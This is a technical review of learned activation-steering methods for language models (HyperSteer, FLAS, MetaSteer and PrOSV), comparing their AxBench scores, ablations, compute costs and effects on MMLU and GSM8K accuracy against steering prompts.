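HyperSteer (June 2025) and flow-based activation steering, or FLAS (May 2026), each try to remove this delay by training a single network on thousands of concepts. The network takes a short description, such as "references to legal terminology", and computes the edit to the activations. HyperSteer outputs a steering vector, while FLAS moves each activation along a path in several steps.

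Such a network can be tested on held-in concepts, which were part of its training data, or on held-out concepts, which were not. The user's requests are new in both cases. ReFT-r1, LoRA and the other trained methods in AxBench can't be applied to a held-out concept, so the steering prompt is the only older method to compare with.

Both networks learned from Concept16k, the largest collection of AxBench training data. It covers about 16,000 concepts, again taken from the labels of Gemma 2 autoencoder features, with 72 example answers per concept, or about 1.15 million in total. The AxBench pipeline from Stanford NLP can generate training data for any list of descriptions. It costs less than one cent per concept, so the whole collection would cost under $160.

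### How HyperSteer turns a description into a vector

A hypernetwork is a network that outputs parameters for another network. *HyperSteer* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) builds its hypernetwork from a copy of the Gemma model it steers. The best version drops the copy's last few layers and adds some new parts, so it is about as large as the original. A small extra network converts the copy's final activation into a vector Δ, and the original model adds Δ to every token's activation at layer 20.

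1. Take a concept's description, a request, and an example answer that contains the concept.
2. Run the hypernetwork to obtain Δ.
3. Run the original model on the request and the answer, with Δ added at layer 20.
4. Adjust the hypernetwork's weights so that the example answer becomes more probable. The original model's weights stay as they are.

The training objective is again language modelling. Unlike in ReFT-r1, the optimiser adjusts the network that produces the vectors, so what the network learns from one concept can carry over to others.

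Sun and colleagues tried three variants, which differ in how much information they receive about the user's request. The no-context variant receives only the concept's description, so its vector is the same for every request, as an ordinary steering vector would be. The in-context variant receives the description followed by the request.

The cross-attention variant gets the description as text and the request as the original model's activations at layer 20. Every layer of the hypernetwork has an added attention module that compares the description's tokens with the request's and mixes in information from the best matches. The vector for the Golden Gate Bridge can then differ between a question about spending $10 and one about drying herbs. The vectors for one concept still point in similar directions, so the request seems to adjust the vector more than replace it.

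The table gives steering scores for both networks at layer 20. The FLAS scores come from a slightly different test, which matters for the later comparison.

| Method | 2B, held-in | 2B, held-out | 9B, held-in | 9B, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering prompt | 0.731 | 0.762 | 1.075 | 1.091 |
| HyperSteer, no context | 0.512 | 0.373 | 0.751 | 0.633 |
| HyperSteer, in-context | 0.547 | 0.480 | 0.842 | 0.760 |
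| HyperSteer, cross-attention | 0.742 | 0.608 | 1.091 | 0.934 |
| FLAS | 1.025 | 1.015 | 1.185 | 1.113 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | – | 0.630 | – |

On the 2B model, the no-context variant scores 0.512 on held-in concepts and ReFT-r1 scores 0.509. One network can therefore store vectors for thousands of concepts, and those vectors work about as well as vectors trained individually.

Giving the hypernetwork the request improves steering, especially when the request is supplied as activations. On held-out concepts for the 9B model, adding the request as text raises the score from 0.633 to 0.760, while supplying its activations through cross-attention raises it to 0.934. The cross-attention variant has fewer layers to keep the number of parameters about equal, so extra size doesn't explain the difference. A more likely reason is that the activations from layer 20 give the hypernetwork information about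 the state it is about to edit.

### "On par" or slightly behind

The paper's abstract describes HyperSteer as "on par" with prompting, while its results section puts it slightly behind. Each description matches the results in a different column of the table.

On held-in concepts, HyperSteer is "on par" with prompting. The cross-attention variant leads the prompt by 0.011 on the 2B model and 0.016 on the 9B model, which closes 105 and 104 per cent of the gap between ReFT-r1 and the prompt. These leads are too small to show that HyperSteer is better. If its scores vary between concepts as much as RePS scores did, the difference between two averages over 500 concepts has a standard error of about 0.023, not counting run-to-run noise in training. HyperSteer was also trained on 72 examples of every held-in concept, while the prompt used none.

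On held-out concepts, HyperSteer trails prompting by 0.154 on the 2B model (80 per cent of the prompt's score) and by 0.157 on the 9B model (86 per cent), so "slightly" understates the gap. Harder concepts explain little of the drop, because the prompt scores a little higher on the held-out list than on the held-in one.

Still, 0.934 is a strong result for a vector that needed no examples of its concept. RePS vectors, each trained for its own concept, scored 0.892 on the same model and layer. The concept lists differ, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests that a general network can do about as well as training a vector for each concept. Sun and colleagues also write that HyperSteer falls behind the best fine-tuning methods, which is true for held-out concepts on the 2B model. On the 9B model, though, even its held-out score is well above LoReFT's 0.777.

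Sun and colleagues built on the AxBench code and used the steering factor with the best score for their sample answers. If the published scores also rely on selecting a factor, each new concept would still need a search for the best one.

### How much more training concepts help

Sun and colleagues trained each variant on sets of 10 to about 16,000 concepts. Each tenfold increase in the number of concepts raised the score on held-out concepts by about the same amount. The cross-attention variant scored highest at every size, but it overtook ReFT-r1 vectors trained on the test concepts only when it was trained on the full 16,000.

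The score was still rising at 16,000 concepts, but the trend is logarithmic, so another gain as large as the one from the last tenfold increase would take about 160,000 concepts. Sun and colleagues think that more varied and more difficult concepts would also help, and that human labels might be better than labels from autoencoder features.

The held-out concepts may not be very new to the method. The split is by label, and the held-out labels include legal terminology, mathematical symbols, time references and Java interfaces. Many autoencoder features respond to subjects like these, so most held-out concepts probably have similar concepts among the 16,000 training labels. Neither research group describes removing near-duplicates. Training on more concepts may help partly because it adds more of these similar ones. The method could score below 0.934 on a concept unlike any in the training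 set.

Sun and colleagues also ran ablations, changing one part of the design at a time, and the results support the same conclusion. They trained cross-attention networks of different depths for the 2B model. A 2-layer network scored 0.707 on held-in concepts and 0.549 on held-out ones, while a 20-layer network scored 0.733 and 0.623. Depth therefore made more difference on held-out concepts, which fits the idea that a shallow network can memorise concepts but interpreting an unfamiliar description takes more layers.

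Starting from Gemma's trained weights instead of random ones raised the held-in score from 0.601 to 0.733 and the held-out score from 0.582 to 0.623. These tests used ten concepts and a single pass through the data, so the standard error is probably around 0.1, and only the general direction of the results is likely to be reliable.

Sun and colleagues also trained the no-context variant to copy finished ReFT-r1 vectors. It scored 0.375 on held-out concepts, about the same as the 0.340 it scored with the language-modelling objective. Scores fell when they trained on example answers written by Gemma-2-2B instead of gpt-4o-mini. Gemma's answers may be worse, but Sun and colleagues also suspect that gpt-4o-mini, as the judge, gives higher scores to text in its own style. If so, all methods trained on gpt-4o-mini's answers have a small advantage over prompting, where Gemma writes in its own style.

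### Steering along a path

HyperSteer still adds one vector to every token. Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, argue that this is too restrictive, and that the right edit depends on the token and may need several steps. Their method, FLAS, learns a velocity field. This is a function v that gives a direction and a speed for any activation h, time t and concept c:

dh/dt = v(h, t, c)

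The path starts from the ordinary activation at time 0 and ends at time T. The model then continues from the activation at the end of the path. T has the same role as the steering factor, because a larger T moves the activation further.

FLAS approximates the path with N straight steps, a procedure known as Euler's method:

hₖ₊₁ = hₖ + (T/N)·v(hₖ, kT/N, c)

The default is three steps and T = 2, so each step covers two thirds of a unit of time. As an invented example, suppose an activation starts at (3, 0), and the velocity is (0, 3) on the first step, (1.5, 1.5) on the second and (3, 0) on the third. The activation moves to (3, 2), then to (4, 3), and ends at (6, 3). If the velocity had stayed at (0, 3), the activation would have moved in a straight line to (3, 6). A constant velocity w moves an activation h to h + T·w, so an ordinary steering vector is a special case of a flow.

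One added block, built like a single layer of the steered model, computes the velocity. It has 97.6 million trainable parameters for Gemma-2-2B and 255 million for Gemma-2-9B. A concept encoder, which is a frozen copy of the steered model's token embedding and first two layers, first turns the concept's description into a list of vectors for the block to use. At every step, the block does the following:

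1. It adds a code for the current time to each token's activation.
2. Each token's activation looks up relevant parts of the encoded description through cross-attention.
3. Each token takes in information from earlier tokens through self-attention.
4. A feed-forward network processes the result. The velocity is the block's output minus its input.

FLAS's cross-attention runs in the opposite direction from HyperSteer's. In HyperSteer, the description attends to the request and produces one vector for all tokens. In FLAS, every token, including each answer token as the model generates it, attends to the description and gets its own edit.

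Jin and colleagues train the network with the language-modelling objective on example answers that contain the concept, drawing T at random between 0.5 and 2. They add a penalty when the average velocities for different concepts point in similar directions. Without it, the network tends to settle early on one direction for all concepts, because the example answers alone provide only a weak training signal for distinguishing them.

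### Does FLAS beat the prompt?

On the 2B model, FLAS scores 0.294 higher than prompting on held-in concepts and 0.253 higher on held-out ones. On the 9B model, the margins are 0.110 and 0.022. Jin and colleagues used T = 2 for every concept, which is stricter than AxBench's factor selection. They conclude that FLAS is the first learned method to outperform prompting consistently.

The comparison has three weaknesses. Jin and colleagues copied the prompt's scores from earlier papers instead of rerunning the prompt. FLAS could generate up to 256 tokens, twice the usual AxBench limit, which tends to raise scores. The held-out concepts also differ from the earlier ones, because the earlier list was not public. Jin and colleagues set aside 500 concepts of their own and scored 100 of them.

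The choice of 100 concepts has little effect on the average. When Jin and colleagues scored all 500 held-out concepts on the 2B model, FLAS averaged 1.003, and five samples of 100 gave averages between 0.994 and 1.023. The length of the answers is a bigger worry. It probably doesn't explain the 0.253 lead on the 2B model, but it could easily explain the 0.022 lead on the 9B model, which is no larger than the standard error of a 100-concept average. Until someone runs the prompt at 256 tokens on the same list, FLAS is at best tied with prompting on held-out concepts for the 9B model.

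Model size matters here as well. From the 2B to the 9B model, the prompt's held-out score rises by 0.329 and HyperSteer's by 0.326, but FLAS's rises by only 0.098, so FLAS loses nearly all of its lead. Neither group tested a model larger than 9B. Jin and colleagues also trained FLAS on Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, where it scored 0.960 on held-out concepts, but they compared that with the prompt's score on Gemma-2-2B, which doesn't show how well prompting works on Qwen.

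Their sample answers show how an answer can get a high score. In one, the request is about caring for a wooden table and the concept is numbers and their formatting. The prompted model compares careful cleaning to a number's precise digits, and the judge gives it 0 for the concept. FLAS numbers the tasks (1 for oil, 2 for cleaning, 3 for polish), adds intervals and a humidity range, and scores 1.5.

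In another case, the request is about Nietzsche's influence and the concept is numerical references. The FLAS answer includes a made-up "High-Impact-Recall-Source" framework with ratings such as "A10B5", and it scores 1.2. The prompted model's ordinary summary of Nietzsche's ideas scores 0. Jin and colleagues picked these cases to show FLAS at its best, so they are not typical. But none of the judge's three ratings measures accuracy, so a method loses no points for inventing facts to bring in a concept.

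### Which parts of FLAS do the work

The number of training concepts matters as much for FLAS as for HyperSteer. Jin and colleagues trained FLAS on 9, 500, about 1,900, about 5,500 and 16,000 concepts. The held-out score on the 2B model rose with each increase and passed prompting's score of 0.762 between about 1,900 and 5,500 concepts. With fewer concepts, a larger T made up for part of the shortfall.

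They also varied individual parts of the design, again on held-out concepts for the 2B model. Removing the cross-attention cuts the score from 1.015 to 0.109, as expected, because the block then receives no information about the concept. Without the penalty for similar velocities, the score is 0.932. At T = 4, twice the largest value in training, the version without the penalty has a fluency rating of about 0.2 out of 2, against 0.85 for the full method. Adding a second or third block brings no gain. Steering at layer 10 gives 1.044, slightly more than at layer 20, and layer 15 gives 0.946.

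FLAS scores 0.837 with one step instead of three, still 0.229 above HyperSteer's 0.608. Going to three steps adds another 0.178, so more than half of the advantage over HyperSteer remains without any curved path. Two likely reasons are the separate edits for each token and the longer answers. The scores for four, five and ten steps are 0.981, 1.011 and 1.020, which looks like noise around a constant level.

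Jin and colleagues also examined the paths in a version with ten steps. The late steps point in similar directions, with a cosine similarity above 0.7 (1 means the same direction, and 0 means a right angle), but their similarity to the early steps is below 0.25. In the three-step version, the total edits to different tokens have an average similarity of 0.294, whereas a fixed vector would give 1.

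The FLAS paper concludes from this that effective steering requires curved paths that vary from token to token. Its measurements show that FLAS uses such paths, but not that other methods need them. HyperSteer ties with prompting on held-in concepts even though it adds the same vector at every token.

### What happened with 500 training concepts

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) later compared 23 methods on the two Gemma 2 models in an independent study, *Does Steering Break Your Model?* They trained HyperSteer and FLAS on a smaller collection of 500 concepts, then tested them on 50 of those concepts, with one steering factor per method. The table gives the rise in steering score over the unsteered model, for requests in English and for the same requests in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

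| Method | 2B, English | 2B, other languages | 9B, English | 9B, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering prompt | 0.844 | 0.846 | 1.028 | 0.978 |
| HyperSteer | 0.584 | 0.335 | 0.913 | 0.698 |
| FLAS | 0.615 | 0.262 | 0.854 | 0.597 |

Both networks trail the prompt everywhere, even on concepts they were trained on, because their responses are less relevant to the request. On the 9B model in English, HyperSteer raises the concept rating by 1.246 and FLAS by 1.150, both more than the prompt's 1.084. But HyperSteer lowers relevance by 0.442 and FLAS by 0.412, while the prompt lowers it by only 0.038.

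Changing the language reduces their gains much more than the prompt's. FLAS keeps 43 per cent of its English gain on the 2B model and 70 per cent on the 9B model, while the prompt keeps 100 and 95 per cent. FLAS also needs more training examples than HyperSteer. When Yang and colleagues cut the training data from 144 examples per concept to 24, half of them without the concept, HyperSteer still gained 0.714 on the 9B model, while FLAS gained only 0.171.

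These results don't overturn the scores from 16,000 concepts, since FLAS also needed thousands of concepts to outscore prompting in its developers' own tests. Some details may have put the networks at a further disadvantage. The HyperSteer network had only four layers, and its learning rate on the 9B model was 16 times the one Sun and colleagues used. The steering prompts were written by DeepSeek-V3.2, a stronger model than gpt-4o-mini. Still, the retraining suggests that the good scores depend on a very large pool of concepts, and perhaps on careful tuning.

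### A shared adapter in place of a shared edit

The more recent *MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) trains on the same large pool but changes the model's weights. It adds one low-rank adapter, much like LoRA, to the attention matrices in every layer, and trains it with direct preference optimisation on pairs of answers from Concept16k and a second version of that collection. The adapted model takes the concept as an input alongside the request. In effect, this is closer to teaching a model to follow concept instructions than to steering its activations.

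Jafari and colleagues reran the prompt themselves instead of copying its scores, which makes the comparison fairer. On concepts outside the training data, they report that their adapter scores 1.51 against the prompt's 1.05 on Gemma-2-2B, and 1.52 against 1.24 on Gemma-2-9B. The adapter gets higher ratings than the prompt for the concept and for fluency, but lower ratings for following the instruction.

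These totals are not AxBench steering scores, however. They match the harmonic mean of the three average ratings, whereas AxBench takes the harmonic mean of each answer's ratings and then averages the results. Suppose one answer gets 2, 2 and 2, and another gets 0, 2 and 2 because it leaves the concept out. AxBench scores them 2 and 0, which average 1. The average ratings are 1, 2 and 2, and their harmonic mean is 1.5. Averaging first hides outright failures, so 1.51 is not comparable with FLAS's 1.015. The adapter may well beat the prompt on AxBench's own measure too, but the published totals do not show whether it does.

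### One shared network against one vector per concept

A steering vector is a few thousand numbers, and using a trained one takes almost no computation. A shared network doesn't need training for each new concept, but it adds computation every time the model answers. Jin and colleagues timed the methods on one data-centre graphics processor. The table lists the delay each method adds, in milliseconds, compared with the unsteered model.

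| Method | Trained parameters, 2B / 9B | Set-up for a new concept | Delay before the answer, 2B / 9B | Delay per token, 2B / 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vector per concept | a few thousand | examples, training and factor selection | under 3 ms | under 1 ms |
| HyperSteer | 2.62 / 9.17 billion | one run of the hypernetwork | 89 / 125 ms | under 1 ms |
| FLAS | 97.6 / 255 million | one run of the two-layer encoder | 20 / 37 ms | 18 / 22 ms |

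HyperSteer computes its steering vector before the answer begins. In the cross-attention variant, the vector depends on the request, so it has to be recomputed for each one, even when the concept stays the same. FLAS can store the encoded concept, but it has to compute three steps for every token the model writes, and after about four tokens it has added more delay than HyperSteer. Over an answer of 128 tokens on the 2B model, FLAS adds about 2.3 seconds to the usual 4.4, and HyperSteer adds less than 0.2. Jin and colleagues expect better code to cut FLAS's slowdown per token on the 2B model from 52 per cent to between 25 and 30 per cent, but they have not yet shown this.

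FLAS needs less memory than HyperSteer. HyperSteer uses a second network as large as the model it steers, which roughly doubles the memory for weights, while the FLAS block is less than 4 per cent of the steered model's size. *HyperTransport* (2026), which applies HyperSteer's idea to image generators, calls HyperSteer's size a practical limitation and uses a hypernetwork about 1,000 times smaller than its target model. It is an open question whether a hypernetwork that small could steer a language model towards unseen concepts.

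Training cost depends on how many concepts a user needs. Sun and colleagues estimate that a single ReFT-r1 vector takes about 666 TFLOPs, or 666 trillion arithmetic operations. For HyperSteer, they measured how much training it took to reach the same loss as ReFT-r1 on ten trained concepts, and divided by the number of concepts in the training set. The result closely follows the curve

TFLOPs per concept = 87.7 + 1,521·e^(−0.0034·c)

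where c is the number of concepts. With 10 concepts the cost is about 1,560 TFLOPs each, more than twice that of a separate vector. The two methods break even at about 284 concepts, and with thousands HyperSteer's cost settles near 88.

The computation per concept makes the method look more efficient than it is for most users, though, because few need all 16,000 concepts. The whole run takes about 1.4 million TFLOPs by this formula, as much as training 2,100 separate ReFT-r1 vectors. Anyone with a few hundred fixed concepts would use less computation by training the vectors one by one. The formula also leaves out any training beyond the point where the losses match. Jin and colleagues give no comparable total for FLAS, but they allowed up to 80,000 updates with 32 examples each, or a little over two passes through their data.

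A trained network also works with only one base model. A developer who moves from Gemma to Qwen has to train a new network, which requires access to Qwen's activations, but can reuse the same steering prompt.

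## PrOSV: vectors that act on four prompt tokens and learn their own strength

HyperSteer and FLAS need no training for each new concept. PrOSV, short for prompt-only steering vector, still trains one vector per concept but removes the search for its steering factor. It adds the vector to only four prompt tokens, whereas earlier steering vectors act on every token of the prompt and the answer. Yuntai Bao and colleagues at Zhejiang University and Ant Group introduced it in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. On AxBench, RePS vectors had beaten the steering prompt only on the 2B model. PrOSV scores 1.102 against the prompt's 1.060 on Qwen2.5-32B, though that lead is less certain than it appears.

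### The search for a factor and the damage from editing every token

Selecting a steering factor for each concept, as AxBench does, is slow, and *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) describes the usual search as computationally demanding. Using one factor per concept is also a compromise, because the best strength can differ from one request to the next, but searching separately for each pair of request and concept would take far more computation.

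The second problem is that adding a vector to every token interferes with everything the model writes. Bao gives an example in a blog post, *Training Prompt-only Steering Vectors in a Principled Manner* (2026). A user asks a small Gemma model about the book *The Art of Thinking Clearly* while the model is steered toward the concept of video and multimedia content. With a vector on every token, the model says the book contains videos, interactive elements and interviews with experts. With PrOSV, it says the book is a good basis for videos about common fallacies. Both answers include the concept, but the first is wrong because a printed book can't contain videos.

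Other researchers have measured similar damage. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) shows that scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, fall as the strength of an "evil" vector rises. Larger models can be affected too. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that steering Llama-3.3-70B towards honesty with one method lowered its MMLU score by about 16 points, while steering it towards compassion with the same method lowered the score by only 4.

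### Training the factor together with the direction

Training the factor α along with the direction w avoids the search, but Bao and colleagues found that this works only with well-chosen settings. They think this is because a steering vector makes the same change to every activation, so it has little room to recover from a bad start. LoReFT is less sensitive to these settings because its edit depends on the activation.

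Bao and colleagues chose the settings using a theory of how training behaves as a model gets wider. The width n is the number of values in an activation. Those values stay about the same size as n grows, so the stability condition requires the values in the edit, α·w, to do the same. For example, if α grows in proportion to √n, the values in w have to shrink in proportion to 1/√n.

One training step changes the edit by

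Δ(α·w) = Δα·w + α·Δw + Δα·Δw

Bao and colleagues require each of the three terms on the right to keep a constant size as n grows. Otherwise one of the two, the factor or the direction, could do nearly all the learning. They use the Adam optimiser, which rescales gradients so that each step changes a number by roughly its learning rate. The last term is therefore about η_α·η_w, the product of the two learning rates, and it stays constant only if the learning rates scale as reciprocals:

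η_α ∝ 1/η_w

The first two terms then require the factor to start on a scale no larger than η_α, and the numbers in w to start on a scale no larger than η_w.

Many settings satisfy these conditions. Bao and colleagues begin with a common random start for w, in which each number has variance λ/n, and this leads to

typical size of a number in w at the start = √(λ/n)

α at the start = β·√n

η_w ∝ 1/√n and η_α ∝ √n

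With λ = 1 and β = 1, α starts at 50 in a model of width 2,500 and the numbers in w are around 0.02, so the edit shifts each number in the activation by about 1. In a model of width 10,000, the starting values are 100 and 0.01, and the shift is still about 1. With a factor fixed at 1, the shift would start at about 0.02 in the first model and 0.01 in the second, which may help explain why vectors trained at that factor did so badly.

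The theory covers only how the settings change with width, so Bao and colleagues still had to search for the values of λ, β and the learning rates on particular models. In tests with ten concepts per model, results were best when β was above 1 and the factor learned faster than the direction. A larger λ helped PrOSV but not vectors applied to every token.

These experiments barely test the scaling rule. The widths of the three models (2,304, 3,584 and 5,120) differ by a factor of 2.2 at most, so √n differs by a factor of about 1.5 at most. The search tried β values of 1, 2, 4 and 8, where even neighbouring values differ by a factor of 2.

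The chosen settings also suggest that joint training changes the factor much less for the preference-trained vector applied to every token than for PrOSV. For the every-token vector on Qwen2.5-32B, the search selected a factor learning rate of 0.01 and 288 training steps. The factor starts at about 72 and can move by only about 3 in that time, so any benefit from joint training must come mostly from a good starting value. For PrOSV on the same model, the rate is 10, so the factor can change substantially. Consistent with this, the final factors varied more between concepts for PrOSV.

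### Why four tokens can be enough

PrOSV edits the first two and last two tokens of a chatbot's prompt, which surround the user's words and are the same for every request. In Gemma 2, the first two mark the start of the text and the start of a turn, and the last two are the word "model" and a line break.

An edit there can still affect the whole answer. As a language model reads the prompt, it stores two lists of numbers, called keys and values, for each token at every layer. Through attention, the model uses them to compute every token of the answer. If PrOSV changes a prompt token's activation at layer 20, that token's keys and values change in all later layers and stay changed while the model writes. Editing the last prompt token also affects the answer directly, because the model predicts the first token of the answer from its activation.

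The fixed wording also helps explain why a fixed vector is enough. The first two tokens come before the request, so their activations are identical every time. The last two come after it and carry some information about it, but Bao argues that they also vary little. An edit that adapts to the activation would then have little to adapt to. For one concept on Gemma-2-2B, Bao trained PrOSV and the simplest form of LoReFT side by side. Their losses fell almost identically, and the learned directions had cosine similarities above 0.96.

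Bao and colleagues compared several choices of tokens to steer, using ten concepts per model and requests of about 13 to 21 tokens. The table gives the best steering score for each choice.

| Tokens edited | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of the prompt and answer | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| All of the prompt | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| First four | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| Last four | 0.69 | 0.77 | 1.08 |
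| First and last | 0.67 | 0.91 | 1.10 |
| First two and last two | 0.70 | 0.92 | 1.16 |
| First four and last four | 0.69 | 0.89 | 1.13 |

Editing the whole prompt gives the highest concept ratings, up to 1.58 out of 2 on Qwen, but the lowest steering scores on all three models, because the model talks about the concept and neglects the request. When only the first four tokens are edited, the model follows the request but neglects the concept, probably because later tokens attend little to most of those four. With ten concepts, each score has a standard error of around 0.1, so the table can't establish that editing the first two and last two tokens is better than editing just the first and last. It does suggest that editing every token is unnecessary.

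Bao and colleagues also looked at attention in Gemma-2-2B for a request about making a cake. With a vector on every token, three of the eight attention heads in the next layer almost stopped attending to the words of the request. With PrOSV, the attention pattern stayed close to normal. This is consistent with PrOSV disturbing the model less, but the comparison covers only one request and one concept.

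Zhu and Zhu (2026) provide more evidence in *One Token Can Be Enough*. They applied existing DiffMean-style steering directions only to the last prompt token or to five tokens starting there. Across four models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, these short edits often kept much of the effect of steering the whole answer and preserved more accuracy. They even influenced the format of a final answer that came after long reasoning.

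Zhu and Zhu also worked out how much stronger an edit to one token has to be to replace an edit to many. To a first approximation,

strength on one token = strength on many × (attention to all the edited tokens ÷ attention to that one token)

If a later token gives 50 per cent of its attention to the edited tokens together and 10 per cent to the last prompt token, an edit to the last prompt token alone has to be five times as strong to have the same effect. A model can still work with an edit this strong. For DiffMean vectors on a Gemma model, *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) used factors of up to 3 on all tokens and up to 50 on the last prompt token alone.

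The two groups disagree about whether an ordinary vector still works when applied to fewer tokens. Bao and colleagues say it doesn't. In their runs, the PrOSV direction and the full-sequence direction for the same concept had a cosine similarity below 0.25. Zhu and Zhu reused ordinary directions successfully, but for refusal, sentiment, politeness and answer formats. These are broad targets, which suit DiffMean, and the narrower AxBench concepts may still need a vector made for the prompt tokens.

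Steering fewer tokens does not always work better. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026), which edits activations with a matrix instead of a vector, found that steering all tokens was slightly better than steering only the last one, by a median of 0.02 to 0.04.

### Scores on AxBench

The table separates the effect of training the factor from the effect of editing fewer tokens. The preference-trained versions with a trained factor use only the positive half of the RePS objective, since they don't need to suppress concepts. The Gemma scores cover 500 concepts and the Qwen scores 100.

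| Method | Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | Qwen2.5-32B, layer 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering prompt | 0.698 | 1.075 | 1.060 |
| *Trained on preferences* | | | |
| Every token, factor selected (RePS) | 0.756 | 0.892 | 0.947 |
| Every token, factor trained | 0.769 | 0.886 | 0.982 |
| PrOSV | 0.803 | 0.905 | 1.102 |
| *Trained by language modelling* | | | |
| Every token, factor selected | 0.663 | 0.788 | 0.798 |
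| Every token, factor trained | 0.736 | 0.821 | 0.919 |
| PrOSV | 0.758 | 0.859 | 1.049 |

On Gemma-2-2B, PrOSV beats the prompt by 0.105, which is several standard errors. It closes 262 per cent of the gap between ReFT-r1 and the prompt, but that gap is only 0.065. On Gemma-2-9B, PrOSV trails the prompt by 0.170 and closes 62 per cent of the gap. RePS closes 59 per cent, and their scores differ by only 0.013, which is within the noise.

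So on the 9B model the main gain is convenience, because PrOSV matches RePS without a search for each concept's factor. The benefit is larger in the language-modelling rows, where training the factor raises the score on all three models and moving to four tokens raises it again. On Qwen, PrOSV reaches 1.049 this way without any pairs of answers.

PrOSV's largest improvement over RePS, 0.155, is also on Qwen. Training the factor accounts for 0.035 of that and the move to four tokens for 0.120. The gain is about three standard errors, so luck in the choice of concepts is unlikely to explain it. Unequal tuning could explain some of it, because Bao and colleagues adapted the RePS settings from those for a Gemma model of similar size and acknowledge that better ones may exist.

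PrOSV is weakest on code and mathematics. When it is trained by language modelling on Gemma-2-2B, its ten lowest-scoring concepts include HTML markup, underscores in variable names and mathematical problem-solving phrases, and none is an ordinary text concept. Seven of the ten have average scores at or near 0.

### The lead of 0.042 on Qwen2.5-32B

Bao and colleagues report how much the scores vary between concepts. The standard deviation is 0.338 for PrOSV and 0.240 for the prompt. With 100 concepts, the standard errors of the two averages are a tenth of that, 0.034 and 0.024. The standard error of the difference is then

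√(0.034² + 0.024²) ≈ 0.041

The lead of 0.042 is about one standard error, so the two methods are statistically tied. The 95 per cent interval runs from roughly −0.04 to 0.12, and if the methods were equal, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur about 30 per cent of the time.

The calculation treats the two sets of scores as independent, although both methods were tested on the same concepts. If the concepts that are hard for the prompt are also hard for PrOSV, the comparison is more precise than the calculation implies. But the two sets of scores would need a correlation of nearly 0.8 for the lead to be statistically significant. That seems unlikely, because each concept's score is based on only about ten answers and so contains a lot of chance variation.

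The result also calls for caution because each vector comes from one training run with one random seed. The 100 concepts are the first 100 on the list for Gemma-2-9B, not a list made for Qwen. The prompt is the standard one, written by gpt-4o-mini, and how much a better prompt would change the result is a question for later. But the baseline seems to be set up correctly, since the same procedure gave 1.079 on Gemma-2-9B, close to the original 1.075.

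A tie is still notable on the 9B model, where the best steering vector in January 2025 scored little more than half as high as the prompt. But PrOSV's scores vary more from concept to concept than the prompt's, so users can rely on it less even where the averages match.

### What steering costs in ability

The AxBench score would not show whether steering had damaged a model's other abilities, such as arithmetic. Bao and colleagues therefore tested the steered models on tinyMMLU and tinyGSM8K, small versions of MMLU and of the GSM8K math word problems, while the vectors or prompts for 50 concepts were active. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the vectors trained on preferences.

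| Method | 2B, MMLU | 2B, GSM8K | 9B, MMLU | 9B, GSM8K | Qwen 32B, MMLU | Qwen 32B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 54.0 | 79.0 | 74.0 | 93.0 | 74.0 | 97.0 |
| Steering prompt | 53.7 | 61.0 | 62.1 | 88.6 | 63.8 | 93.4 |
| PrOSV | 51.3 | 50.3 | 56.2 | 66.8 | 59.2 | 79.2 |
| Every token | 37.8 | 5.6 | 41.3 | 4.2 | 39.2 | 6.9 |
| Every token, half strength | 49.5 | 28.4 | 67.7 | 59.1 | 62.1 | 77.6 |

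Putting a vector on every token cuts the share of word problems that Qwen2.5-32B solves from nearly all to 6.9 per cent. PrOSV avoids most of this drop but still lowers accuracy by 17.8 points, five times as much as the prompt does. Among the methods at full strength, the prompt has the smallest loss in every column.

Some of the lost points come from how the answers are marked. When the concept is about programming, a steered model sometimes writes Python code that would compute the right number but doesn't give the number itself, and Bao and colleagues mark the answer wrong. In one case, Qwen wrote code that correctly calculated the cost of a food delivery, including the fee and the tip, and got no credit. This marking problem affects all the methods and can hardly explain a fall to 6.9 per cent.

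The last row of the table complicates the case for PrOSV. Halving the strength of the vector that acts on every token brings Qwen back to 77.6 per cent on the word problems, about level with PrOSV, and to a slightly higher score on MMLU. Much of the damage therefore comes from the strength of the edit, not only from the number of tokens edited. Bao and colleagues tested the weaker vector's steering only against users who asked the model to avoid the concept. On Qwen it scored 0.141 in that test, so it had lost most of its effect there. Its effect on ordinary AxBench requests is unknown.

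In the same test, PrOSV scored 0.775, compared with 0.925 for the full-strength vector on every token and 0.125 for the steering prompt, which a user can easily override. PrOSV is somewhat easier to override than an ordinary vector, but it preserves much more of the model's ability.

The word problems also test steering on long prompts, because the five worked examples before each problem bring the prompt to about 1,000 tokens. The score measures how well Qwen's answers combined the concept with the problem. It was 1.47 with the steering prompt, 1.08 with PrOSV and 0.90 with a vector on every token. The prompt leads PrOSV by more than five standard errors here, whereas the two nearly tied on AxBench.

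PrOSV scores below prompting because its answers express the concept less strongly. They follow the instruction about as well as the prompted ones (1.92 against 1.95) and are slightly more fluent, but their concept rating is 1.02 against 1.55. The concept is weaker still on the smaller models, with ratings of 0.61 on Gemma-2-9B and 0.36 on Gemma-2-2B. PrOSV's steering scores on those models, 0.58 and 0.39, are below those of a vector applied to every token.

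Prompt length is a likely cause, since the four edited tokens share the model's attention with a thousand others. The training requests for Qwen averaged only 14 tokens, so training did not prepare the vectors for long prompts. But the subject matter and the permitted length of the answers also changed, and these runs don't separate the three effects. Training PrOSV on long prompts would directly test whether prompt length is the cause.

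Zhu and Zhu found that the comparison with prompting also depends on the task. Prompts worked well for sentiment, politeness and putting a mathematical answer in a box. Short edits gave stronger control over refusing harmful requests and over writing the answer in plain text, which goes against the model's tendency to box it.

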